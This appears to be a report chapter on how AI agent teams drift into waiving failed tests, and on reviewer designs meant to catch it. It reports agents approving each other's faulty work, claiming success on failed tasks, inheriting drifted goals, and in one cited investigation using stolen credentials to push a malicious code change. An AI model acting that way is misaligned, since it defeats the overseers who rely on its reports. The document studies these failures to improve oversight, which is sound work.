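A sound agent that moves into a drifted group may see a problem that the others don't. Psychologists have studied a similar situation since 1985, when Stasser and Titus introduced the "hidden profile" task (*Consilience*, 2026). In this task, the facts that everyone in the group knows point to the wrong choice, and facts that only individual members know point to the right one. Human groups often talk mostly about what everyone already knows and choose wrongly.

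Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, which discussed two options in a decision such as hiring or buying property, then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17 to 36% of the time, worse than chance, because the shared facts favoured the wrong option. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time, so the agents could judge the evidence but failed to pool it.

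In the shop, every agent knows about the forty waivers, but the newcomer may be the only one that has traced a double refund to one of them. It has to report this, and the others may not act on the warning even if it is correct. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of organizing agents to solve competition mathematics problems. Useful criticism changed the next answer 33.6% of the time when a separate reviewer sent it to the solver, and 93.5% of the time when three agents discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it, although the three agents' warnings were less often correct. The designs differed in several ways, so the need for approval may not explain the whole gap. But requiring the solver to acknowledge the reviewer's advice lowered accuracy, which suggests that acknowledgment alone isn't enough.

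### Choosing a rotation

**Whom to rotate.** The team should move sound agents into reviewing and reset drifted ones. The swap test can help tell them apart if the team runs it on each instance. The reviewer must also be able to find the faults, since *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found that reviewers below a certain competence changed nothing. Rotating copies of one model won't add skill. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), teams of three with the same model in every role did about as well as one agent. A team that already uses several models should keep each where it performs well. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that choosing a suitable model for each role beat random assignment by up to 29.7%, depending on the task.

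Auditors rotate after years, but Cahyono's fresh DeepSeek pairs were accepting each other's work against the rule within four episodes. The shop should therefore schedule rotation by the number of reviews a pair has done together instead of by months. It can plot the waiver rate against that number and separate the pair before the rate usually starts to rise. If the rate rises just as fast after every change of partner, the cause is probably in the agents' memories, the shared record or the task, and more frequent rotation won't fix it.

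The best choice for a reviewer is probably an instance with no memory except a short list of known shortcuts. As in a handover note, the former worker should list facts, such as "three waivers cite a rerun that does not appear in the test log". Deleting only the suspicious parts of a worker's memory is less reliable. Cahyono tested three models, deleting either the past chat, the private reflections or the reasons given with verdicts. The rule-breaking continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part, but it stopped in all three models when everything was wiped.

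Any reviewer should be able to block a merge, but only by pointing to evidence such as a failed test that nobody has investigated. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had agents write market reports on 43 laptops, once with a manager that could force revisions and once with one that could only comment. The reports with forced revisions were less useful and less clear, and contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could". First drafts were about equally good in both cases, so the damage seems to have come from revising analysis that the manager could not verify.

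A blocked change should still go through the automatic tests. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) studied teams that could get feedback on an answer only after their reviewer approved it. The reviewers often withheld approval, so the teams lacked information they needed to correct their mistakes. In one experiment with 400 problems, submitting an answer in every cycle raised the correction rate for failed first answers from 19.8% to 61.3%.

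Approval shouldn't override a failed test, either. The reviewers in Kim and colleagues' experiments approved 49% of the submissions that an automatic grader rejected, sometimes repeating the worker's claim that the job was complete. In the shop, lifting a block should require a repair or an investigation that shows the failure was flaky. If the worker and the reviewer still disagree, a person should decide.

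## Using a fresh instance of the same model as reviewer

The shop can also keep its workers in place and have a new instance check each change before it enters the main version. This reviewer has no earlier waivers to defend and hasn't spent six hours on the change. But it has the same weights as the worker, so it shares the worker's taste, including any tendency to dismiss a test that fails now and then. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the reviewer may also read the same misleading documentation and repeat the worker's assumptions.

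### How models judge their own work

Models rate work more leniently when it appears in a conversation as their own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions such as code patches, either in the conversation that produced them or in a new context where a user presented them. The probability that a working patch was rated above a faulty one was 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 when the model had written the patch in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for faulty patches. In another test, planted comments had led models to write insecure code, and in one setting models were five times as likely to approve that code when it appeared in their own turn.

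Telling a model "you wrote this" made little difference, usually less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The bias came from where the work appeared in the conversation, so a new context largely avoids it and the team doesn't need to hide who wrote the work. Letting models reason longer didn't reliably reduce the bias.

A team could easily overlook this bias, because in the same kind of test, ratings of another model's patches were about as accurate in either format. The shop would therefore have to test a self-reviewing worker on the worker's own changes. Khullar and colleagues used short conversations, so their results don't measure the bias in an instance that has been running for a week.

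*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output, even though they corrected the same errors when these came from outside.

### Reviewing in the same session or a new one

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of review gives a weaker result. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed each item three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews.

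| Review | Planted errors found | Complaints that matched a planted error | Combined score (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| New session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| New session, work and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |

A review in a new session was clearly better than a second review in the old session, but its small lead over a single review in the old session wasn't statistically significant. The first version of the paper had reported a significant lead over the single review, but the lead lost significance when Song excluded one run whose recorded findings might not have been unedited model output. The reviews in the old session were also in Korean and those in the new session in English, which could have helped either side.

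Even the best reviews found little more than a quarter of the errors. Adding a second fresh instance helps somewhat. In Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two fresh instances together found 42.7% of the errors.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, measured whether review improves the finished work. They tested 17 ways of checking with seven coding models. Some prompted the agent to recheck its work when it tried to finish, and others sent the work to a separate critic with a fresh context. The critic could run its own tests but couldn't change anything.

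| Check | Gain on Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Gain on SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent rechecks its own work at the end | 0.7 to 6.0 points | −0.5 to 6.2 points |
| Separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 3.9 to 6.6 points |

The critic raised total costs by at most 25%, while the versions that rejected the agent's work and told it to continue raised them by about 50 to 75%. In one case an agent had rewritten a COBOL program in Python, and the new program had passed the agent's own checks. The critic tried a calculation with a negative result and found that the new program printed a minus sign where the old format had no room for one, and the agent then fixed the error.

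The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which none of the workers used, so these gains reflect both a fresh context and different weights. The two workers that were also Qwen models gained more than average from this critic on Terminal-Bench and less than average on SWE-bench. It is therefore hard to tell how much a fresh instance of the worker's own model would have helped.

### The leniency that remains

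In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested reviewers that had no part in the work and didn't know who had done it. Ten models each judged 2,180 pieces of code that agents had submitted as finished, half of which were wrong. On average, the models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The three OpenAI models were stricter but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code.

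These differences suggest that much of a reviewer's leniency comes from the model itself. A fresh instance of a lenient model is probably still lenient, and a fresh instance of a strict one will block a lot of good work.

A reviewer may also miss the kinds of fault its own model tends to make. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed code written by its own model and two others, seeing only the code. It found 16 to 17% of the known problems in its own model's code, compared with 24 to 28% in the others' code. But its own model's code had only about half as many known problems, and those may have been harder to spot.

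In one respect, the shop's reviewer has an easier job than Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers, who had to discover whether anything was wrong. A failed test shows the shop's reviewer where to look, so it only has to insist that somebody investigate. Faults that no test catches would still often get past the reviewer.

When several fresh reviewers check the work, letting a minority of them block it reduces leniency more than a majority vote does, according to *Beyond Consensus* (2025). The gain is limited if every reviewer is lenient. In that study, AI judges assessing feedback on 366 faulty student programs recognized over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

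### Anthropic's evaluator

The Anthropic engineer who stopped resetting agents when newer models arrived still used a separate evaluator to judge the agents' work. Agents had confidently praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre, especially in design, where no test can measure quality.

Separating the two jobs didn't remove the leniency, because the evaluator still tended to be generous to work by a language model. In early runs it found real faults, then rationalized them as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. An evaluator like this would be little help to the shop, whose agents also know about the failures and have reasons to let them pass.

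To correct this, the engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for places where its judgement differed from the engineer's own, and changed its instructions. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds. The engineer still found tuning the evaluator much easier than making a worker critical of its own output.

The evaluator also had less room to excuse faults. Before each stage, it and the worker agreed on what "done" would mean, in one case setting 27 criteria for a game's level editor. The evaluator then clicked through the running program as a user would. The stage failed if any grade fell below its minimum, so a good score for design couldn't make up for a broken feature.

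The tuned evaluator caught serious gaps, such as a record button in a music program that switched on and off but didn't capture any sound. It still missed small layout problems and bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly. With a newer model, the engineer found the evaluator worth the cost only for tasks the worker couldn't do reliably alone. This is one engineer's account, and it includes no measurement of how much the evaluator contributed by itself.

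The method also depends on whose judgement the reviewer learns to match. If someone who has approved the shop's waivers for three months does the tuning, the reviewer will learn to approve them too. The shop should tune the reviewer on some of the outsider-labelled failures from its swap test and check the result on the rest.

### When the reviewer reads the worker's account

A reviewer with no history can still adopt the worker's view by reading about the work. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, describes how this happened to AI analysts in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had about 1,300 transcripts to read, mostly from agents that had used an unauthorized message board. Roughly 700 agents on the board had gone on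 to attack another company's systems. Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators left much of the reading to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

These analysts often adopted the perspective of the agent they were reading about without questioning it. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst didn't clearly explain that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, asked to look again, thought the first might have overstated the problem because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

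The second analyst's mistake is very similar to one a reviewer could make in the shop, where other agents have also approved every waiver. The investigators saw no sign that either analyst was lying. They give no figure for how often such mistakes happened, but they found that better prompts helped somewhat. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a different OpenAI model from the analysts, so a reviewer can adopt a worker's view without having the same weights.

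Judges of agents that operate computers have a similar weakness. In *OSReward* (2026), they accepted failed tasks about three times as often as they rejected successful ones. Their verdicts depended far more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, and they tended to accept failed runs that ended with a claim of success.

Withholding the worker's entire account would also have a drawback. Luo and colleagues gave reviewers the history of how an agent had written its code, presented in several forms, and counted how many of 882 known problems the reviewers found.

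| What the reviewer saw | Known problems found, on average |
| --- | --- |
| Code only | 23.0% |
| Code and full history | 25.9% |
| Code first, then the history to challenge the first assessment | 27.1% |
| Code and the agent's messages | 29.0% |
| A list of questions drawn from the history, then the code | 30.4% |

The history helped because it gave the reviewer leads to check. For example, one agent wrote that its new code would still respect users' custom settings, and the reviewer tested this claim and found it was false. However, when GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed code written by the same model, the full history slightly reduced the share of problems found, while the other methods didn't reduce it.

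Reading the code first wasn't the best method in Luo and colleagues' study, but they counted only the problems that reviewers found and didn't test whether an explanation could persuade a reviewer to excuse a problem. The histories also came from single tasks, without months of precedents. The shop needs the leads in its workers' explanations, but it also needs the reviewer to form a judgement before reading them.

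### Two verdicts

The shop can get both by releasing the material in stages:

1. The software gives a fresh instance the original rule from the version history and the raw work, meaning the ticket, the code change and the complete test output.
2. The reviewer runs its own checks and writes a verdict with its evidence. The software saves this where neither the reviewer nor the worker can edit it.
3. The software releases the team's explanations, including the worker's notes and the waiver file.
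4. The reviewer writes a second verdict and names whatever changed its mind.

During the first stage, the software has to block access to the waiver file, because a reviewer that can search the whole project may open it on its own. The software should also hide labels such as "flaky" in the code or the test output until the third stage, because they are explanations too.

In terms of the earlier swap test, a fresh instance gives the first verdict with the original record and the second after it has also seen the current record. The difference between the two verdicts shows how the team's explanations affect a reviewer.

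| Change | Reason the reviewer gives | What it probably means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block to approve | A fact it can check, such as an outage at the payment provider when the test failed | The reviewer lacked information |
| Block to approve | An earlier waiver, or an assurance that the failure is harmless | The drifted norm has persuaded the reviewer |
| Approve to block | An admission, such as "not rerun" | The explanation revealed a problem that the raw work didn't show |

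As an invented example, suppose the shop tries this on 100 past failures, 40 caused by real faults and 60 flaky. At first the reviewer approves two of the real faults and 20 of the flaky failures. After reading the explanations, it approves 14 and 50. The explanations remove 30 needless blocks but let 12 more faults through.

The reviewer's reasons can help separate bad reversals from good ones. Suppose nine of the 12 bad reversals cite only an earlier waiver, and so do six of the 30 good ones. If the shop sends those 15 cases for investigation, three more faults get through instead of 12, and 24 of the needless blocks still disappear. This works only if someone checks the facts the reviewer cites, since a reviewer may give a respectable reason for a decision it made on other grounds.

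If the reviewer keeps its verdict after reading the explanations, it may have considered and rejected them, or it may be defending what it wrote. Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their work too kindly when it appears in their own earlier turn, as the first verdict now does. To find out, the shop can give a sample of the same cases to other fresh instances that see all the material at once. If those instances approve many more real faults, writing the first verdict has made the reviewer harder to persuade. That could be useful, because the reviewer wrote that verdict when it had only the rule and the evidence.

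The shop should end the instance after each review. A reviewer that handled a hundred changes in one session would build up its own precedents, and they would influence its first verdict on the next change.

If the reviewer's first verdicts include approvals of failures that an outsider would block, the explanations can't have caused this, because the reviewer hadn't seen them yet. The cause may be a precedent in the code itself, an unclear rule or the model's own leniency.

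## Bringing in a differently trained model

If a fresh reviewer approves real faults before it has read the waiver file, another instance of the same model will probably approve many of the same faults. A model trained by another developer may have different weaknesses because its data and training methods differ, so it might catch some faults the first model misses. How much this helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes and on what the new model reads when it joins the team.

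### How alike instances of one model are

Anthropic has seen several cases of agents making the same choice, including the 18 out of 30 that chose the same branch name. In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several agents, in more than one run, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws scenes by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

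Similar agents can also bring down a shared system. In another experiment, agents had to get their jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run the system received 2.4 million and accepted 117.

Agents that choose the same title might still catch each other's mistakes, so a more useful measure is how often their errors coincide. Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared repeated answers from one model with answers from different models of similar accuracy. On a set of hard questions, the correlation between errors was 0.80 for repeated answers and 0.42 for different models. A correlation of 0 means errors coincide only as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always fall on the same questions.

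### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss a fault with probability m, and their misses have correlation r. The probability that both miss it is

m² + r·m(1 − m)

The m² term is the chance that both reviewers miss the fault if their misses are independent. The rest is the overlap that correlation adds, which can't exceed m(1 − m) because the reviewers can't have more misses in common than either one has in total. The table shows the results for 100 faults when each reviewer misses 30.

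| Correlation | Faults that both miss | Extra faults the second reviewer catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.42 (Chen's different models) | 18 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 22 | 8 |
| 0.8 (Chen's repeated answers) | 26 | 4 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 |

If these correlations held for code review, a different model of the same quality would catch three times as many extra faults as a second instance of the first model. But 18 faults would still get past both models, twice the nine that a team would expect if it assumed the models were independent.

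Song measured the overlap in actual reviews, using the 150 errors planted in work by Claude Opus 4.6. In one round, a fresh instance of Claude found 56 of them and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 57% and missed 65 errors, while two instances of Claude found 43%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% on nearly the same material, and the mixed pair's lead over them wasn't statistically significant. So the gain may come as much from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer as from its being a different one.

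### Whether different developers' models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether different models make the same mistakes. It compares the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

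The 60% figure can't be used as r in the formula, because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while r depends on how often both are wrong. A reviewer can be wrong about a real fault only by approving it, so two reviewers that both miss the fault always give the same wrong answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for another problem. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so accurate models look alike simply because they are accurate. Their measure removes this:

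similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five small open-weight models (which anyone can download) were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. Among the strongest models, sharing a developer made almost no difference to the correlation, which was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

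The overlap also appears in tasks closer to real work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents (2026)*, agents wrote 48 programs to the same specification. Programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if their failures were independent. A few kinds of bug recurred, even in programs written by different agents in different languages.

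Stronger models seem to err more alike, although the tests may exaggerate this. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong on some questions, every strong model will appear to fail them, and those questions will make up a larger share of a strong model's few errors. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, and the correlation among the strongest models' errors hardly changed on the main benchmark. But they measured difficulty by how small models did, which wouldn't reveal questions that mislead only strong models.

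Two strong models with highly correlated errors can still be wrong together less often than two weak ones. With Hossain and colleagues' figures, the formula predicts that two of their three best models would both be wrong in about 5% of cases, compared with about 16% for two of the small models.

### What a new model inherits

The models in these tests saw little besides a question. In a drifted team, an outsider also sees the team's notes and precedents. If two reviewers both believe the note "known flaky, waived", they will miss the same faults, however differently their developers trained them. Suppose the note raises each reviewer's miss rate from 0.3 to 0.5 and the correlation between their misses from 0.42 to 0.8. The share of faults that both miss then rises from 18% to 45%.

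*Inherited Goal Drift* is the most direct test of what happens when a different model takes over from one that has drifted. GPT-4o mini ran the fictional profit-seeking hedge fund for 30 steps and drifted towards low-emission shares under pressure from stakeholders. The researchers took one of these runs and had newer models continue it for 10 more steps, with the same instructions and the same kind of pressure, using 10 random seeds. They measured drift at each step as

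drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in shares that suit the goal − money in shares that don't) / total budget

An agent with all its money in profitable shares scores 0, one with none scores 1, and one with 80% scores 0.2. Only current holdings count, so a model can return to 0 by selling what it inherited.

Every newer model stayed at or very near 0 for 30 steps when it started from scratch. The next table shows what the models did after taking over. Its last column repeats each model's result from when the researchers rewrote its goal but left its own history in place. "Thinking" versions reason at length before they act.

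| Model | Taking over from GPT-4o mini | Continuing its own history under a new goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | Recovered consistently | Switched |
| GPT-5-mini | Recovered consistently | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | Usually recognized the goal but struggled to pursue it | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (standard) | Adopted the drift and usually added to it | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Usually recognized the goal but struggled to pursue it | Generally switched |
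| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (standard) | Typically adopted some drift | Kept the old goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift and usually added to it | Kept the old goal |

In a harder version, GPT-4o mini was given a temporary goal of cutting emissions and was then supposed to go back to pursuing profit. The newer models replaced it 10 steps after it should have switched back. When the temporary phase had lasted 16 steps, only GPT-5.1 and the thinking version of Gemini consistently brought drift back to 0. After 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones that GPT-4o mini had bought.

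In the first test, GPT-5-mini struggled to recover until the instructions stated that the whole budget, including existing investments, had to serve the goal. The shop could similarly add to its rule that old waivers are also open to review.

The researchers tested models on their own histories because models may favour their own output. The test can't show whether a model's own past is harder to escape than another model's, because the earlier trades were correct when the model made them and no model received an equivalent history from another model. But the standard version of Gemini dropped its own old goal at once and still adopted GPT-4o mini's drift, so having different weights from the agent that drifted didn't protect it.

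The size of the effect depends on the task. The researchers also had agents order a hospital emergency room queue. The agents were told to put insured patients first but were pressured to put the sickest first, so many people would consider drift an improvement here. The researchers measured drift as the share of patient pairs in the wrong order, using five seeds. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. The researchers suspect that models recovered more easily because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The main trading result rests on a single run by GPT-4o mini, and a different transcript might have been more or less persuasive.

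Testing how well a model follows instructions in general doesn't show whether it will resist drift. When the main instructions and a user's message gave opposite goals, Qwen3-235B followed the main instructions more reliably than any model except the two from OpenAI, yet it was among the worst at resisting inherited drift. Ordinary accuracy is also a poor guide, since *Pigeonholing (2026)* found that models' accuracy on clean questions had little relation to their accuracy after seeing a context full of errors. The shop would have to test candidates on its own waiver file.

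### Reviewer or replacement

The shop could use the outside model to replace the worker or to review the worker's changes. A replacement should start with an empty context, because if it continues the old instance's session, it is in the same position as the models that took over from GPT-4o mini. A reviewer can read the old history as someone else's work, which probably makes it easier to criticize.

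Low correlation between two models' errors helps only when the new model is added as a reviewer. If the old model misses 30% of faults and the new one misses a different 30%, replacing one with the other leaves the number of missed faults unchanged. Having both check each change would catch more.

If the new model is better at the work, though, it may be better to replace the old one. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write and review solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected one. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

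| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

As a reviewer, Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's faulty programs and broke five that worked. GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's and broke 13. Most of the improvement in GPT-5.5's work didn't need a different model, because a review by GPT-5.5 itself gained 13 of the 18 points that Claude's review gained. GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer did no better than Claude writing alone and cost about twice as much per task.

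These figures measure programming skill, but the shop's main problem is that its agents waive failed tests they could investigate. A more skilful model may waive them just as often. The damage GPT-5.5 did came from rewriting. In one case it replaced a working method with a new one that failed. A reviewer that can block changes but not edit them can't do this, though it can still waste people's time.

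### A weaker outsider or a stronger insider

Small, cheap models look attractive as outsiders because their errors have so little to do with those of strong models. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the correlation between a frontier model (one of the most capable) and a small open-weight one was only 0.07, compared with 0.44 between two frontier models. When two reviewers have different miss rates m₁ and m₂, the probability that both are wrong is

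m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The frontier models were wrong in about 11% of cases and the small ones in about 34%. In 100 cases, a frontier model would therefore make about 11 mistakes. By this formula, a small model would correctly dispute about six of those mistakes and wrongly dispute about 29 of the 89 correct judgements. A second frontier model would correctly dispute five or six of the mistakes and wrongly dispute about the same number of correct judgements. Using the small model for its independence would catch almost no extra mistakes here, and someone would have to deal with five times as many false alarms.

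Song got similar results with a lightweight, differently trained model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It scored 24 to 27% on a combined measure of finding errors and avoiding false complaints, while a fresh instance of the model that had written the work scored 28.6%. *When Does Verification Pay Off? (2025)* found that as models get stronger, they become better at checking the work of other model families and worse at checking their own. A strong model from another family is therefore the best choice if the team can afford one.

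A team shouldn't give a differently trained model an equal vote if that model is weak. Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models. On hard questions, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member, because the weaker models outvoted the best one. A weak model can still raise questions for a stronger reviewer to investigate.

### How different is different enough

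Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Models are also more lenient when they review similar models. Goel and colleagues tested nine models as judges, and all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models (2026)* links shared failures to how models were made, but developers publish too little about training for a buyer to judge this directly.

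Results in Song's experiment also varied with the kind of work. On technical tutorials, which Claude had written, every set-up with an outside model scored higher than every set-up with Claude. On code, a fresh instance of Claude scored highest. Song didn't test these differences for significance, but they are a reason not to choose a code reviewer based on its results on documents.

The shop can measure the difference itself, using failures that an outsider has labelled. In this invented example, the current reviewer has approved 60 of 200 real faults, and the team tests three candidates for second reviewer. The team also gives the candidates 100 flaky failures to see how many each blocks needlessly.

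| Second reviewer | Real faults it misses | Faults that both miss | Extra faults caught | Needless blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh instance of the same model | 60 | 51 | 9 | 8 |
| Strong outside model | 50 | 42 | 18 | 10 |
| Weaker outside model | 70 | 36 | 24 | 30 |

The weaker outside model catches the most faults that the present reviewer lets through, even though it misses the most faults by itself. Whether catching six more faults is worth 20 more needless blocks depends on what a double refund costs compared with an investigation. But the comparison used only 60 faults, and a difference of six could easily be chance, so the team should add cases before choosing the weaker model.

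The candidates should take the test twice, once with only the raw work and once with the waiver file as well. If a model catches 24 extra faults in the first test but only three in the second, its weights are different enough, but it follows the team's norm once it has read the file. Such a model would keep some of its value if it read the file only after writing a first verdict.

Adding a third or fourth outside model helps less than the correlation between pairs suggests. Hossain and colleagues estimate that a group of n judges is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, where r is the correlation between pairs. Their three best models, with r at 0.56, are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed the same 17 (5.2%). Estimates from the pairwise correlations had put this share at about 2%.

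The form of the question also affects whether models fail together. When Chen's models answered graduate-level science questions by choosing from a list, at least one model got each question right. When they had to write their own answers to 79 of these questions, they all got the same 10 wrong. A reviewer that has to find a fault is doing something closer to writing an answer, while one that only has to decide whether a failed test needs investigation is doing something closer to choosing from a list.

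### False alarms from missing local knowledge

An outside model will object to some things that are fine. Song counted 1,995 complaints by outside models that matched no planted error and attributed 187 of them to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool didn't exist. Song sorted the complaints by keyword and didn't check them by hand. Some of the 1,995 may have been real errors that nobody had planted.

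Song's reviewers looked at separate pieces of work with no local history, but the shop has plenty of it. Suppose its payment provider shuts down the test system for 15 minutes every night. An outsider that sees a payment test fail at 02:05 will block the change, and somebody will spend time finding out why the test failed. It would be a more serious error to ask the shop to remove the 30-second delay that prevents double refunds.

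The team may reply to such objections that the reviewer doesn't know how the shop works. A drifted team would say the same to defend its waivers, so the shop can check whether the local reason rests on evidence beyond the team's own habits. The provider's published maintenance schedule would count, as would a log of the refund that almost went out twice. If the team's only reason is "We always waive this one", the block should stand until someone investigates.

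The team can keep a short list of confirmed reasons, each with its source, and have the software show it to the reviewer after its first verdict. The team should also count how often each kind of objection turns out to be right. If nine in ten objections about payment tests are wrong, workers will soon stop reading them, including the ones that are right, so it is better to give the reviewer the missing facts or stop sending it those cases.

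## Correcting the shared record

Resets, new reviewers and outside models all leave the shop's waiver file in place, so any newcomer can pick up the old practice by reading it. To end the practice, the team has to correct the file and every other part of the shared record that reflects it. The team also has to keep what the agents have correctly learned about the shop, much of which is in the same files.

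### How a waiver becomes policy

The instance that wrote the first waiver had rerun the payment test and seen it pass. Its successors found only the words "known flaky, waived", which could easily be mistaken for a general policy. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* (Rodan, 2005) quotes a 1988 paper by Barbara Levitt and James March on the same effect in human organizations. Routines pass on the lessons of experience but not the experience itself, so a later employee can follow a routine without knowing when it stops making sense.

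Each successor then adds its own waiver. Forty entries look like forty separate judgements that such failures are harmless, although most rely on earlier entries. The file becomes more persuasive as it grows, even if nobody has learned anything new about the tests.

Deleting the file may not be enough. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop they call error reproduction. A stored rule influences what an agent does, the agent's actions go into its logs, and another agent later infers the same rule from those logs. Suppose the shop deletes its waiver file but has an instance summarize recent work every night. The instance sees that agents usually merged after a payment failure, and writes that payment failures don't block a merge. Wang and colleagues found links between earlier and later rules that fit this account but don't prove that the earlier rules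 caused the later ones.

Rewriting the file may not help either. When a model repeatedly rewrites a memory, claims that were already wrong tend to survive, a problem *KEEPER* (2026) calls "self-consistency bias".

A stored note can also affect decisions it was never meant to cover. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's general preferences, such as saving money, and then assigned them professional tasks where those preferences didn't apply. The agents chose worse tool settings at rates of 38 to 83%, compared with 5 to 12% when the memories were neutral. The researchers had refined the scenarios to provoke the problem, so rates in ordinary use are probably lower. But all eight models showed the problem, and neither warnings in the prompt nor relevance filters fully prevented it. A waiver that names only the payment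 test may still make agents less strict about the refund test.

### How written drift adds up

Resets alone can't contain this drift. Suppose each working session adds one unit of drift, and agents write a fifth of it into the shared record. The rest exists only in the running instance's context, so a reset clears it but leaves the fifth in the record.

| Remedy | Drift after 50 sessions |
| --- | --- |
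| None | 50 units |
| Reset after every session | 10 units, all in the record |
| Reset after every session, and restore the record every 10 sessions | Never more than 2 units in the record |

Resetting removes 80% of the drift, but the rest, which agents write into the shared record, keeps growing by 0.2 units per session. After 250 sessions it reaches 50 units, the level that the team without resets reached after 50 sessions. Better handover notes might halve the share that agents write down, but recorded drift would still grow, only half as fast. Restoring the record stops this growth, because recorded drift can then never exceed the amount that builds up between two restorations.

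Restoring the record without resets would achieve much less, because the old instances would write the drift back in.

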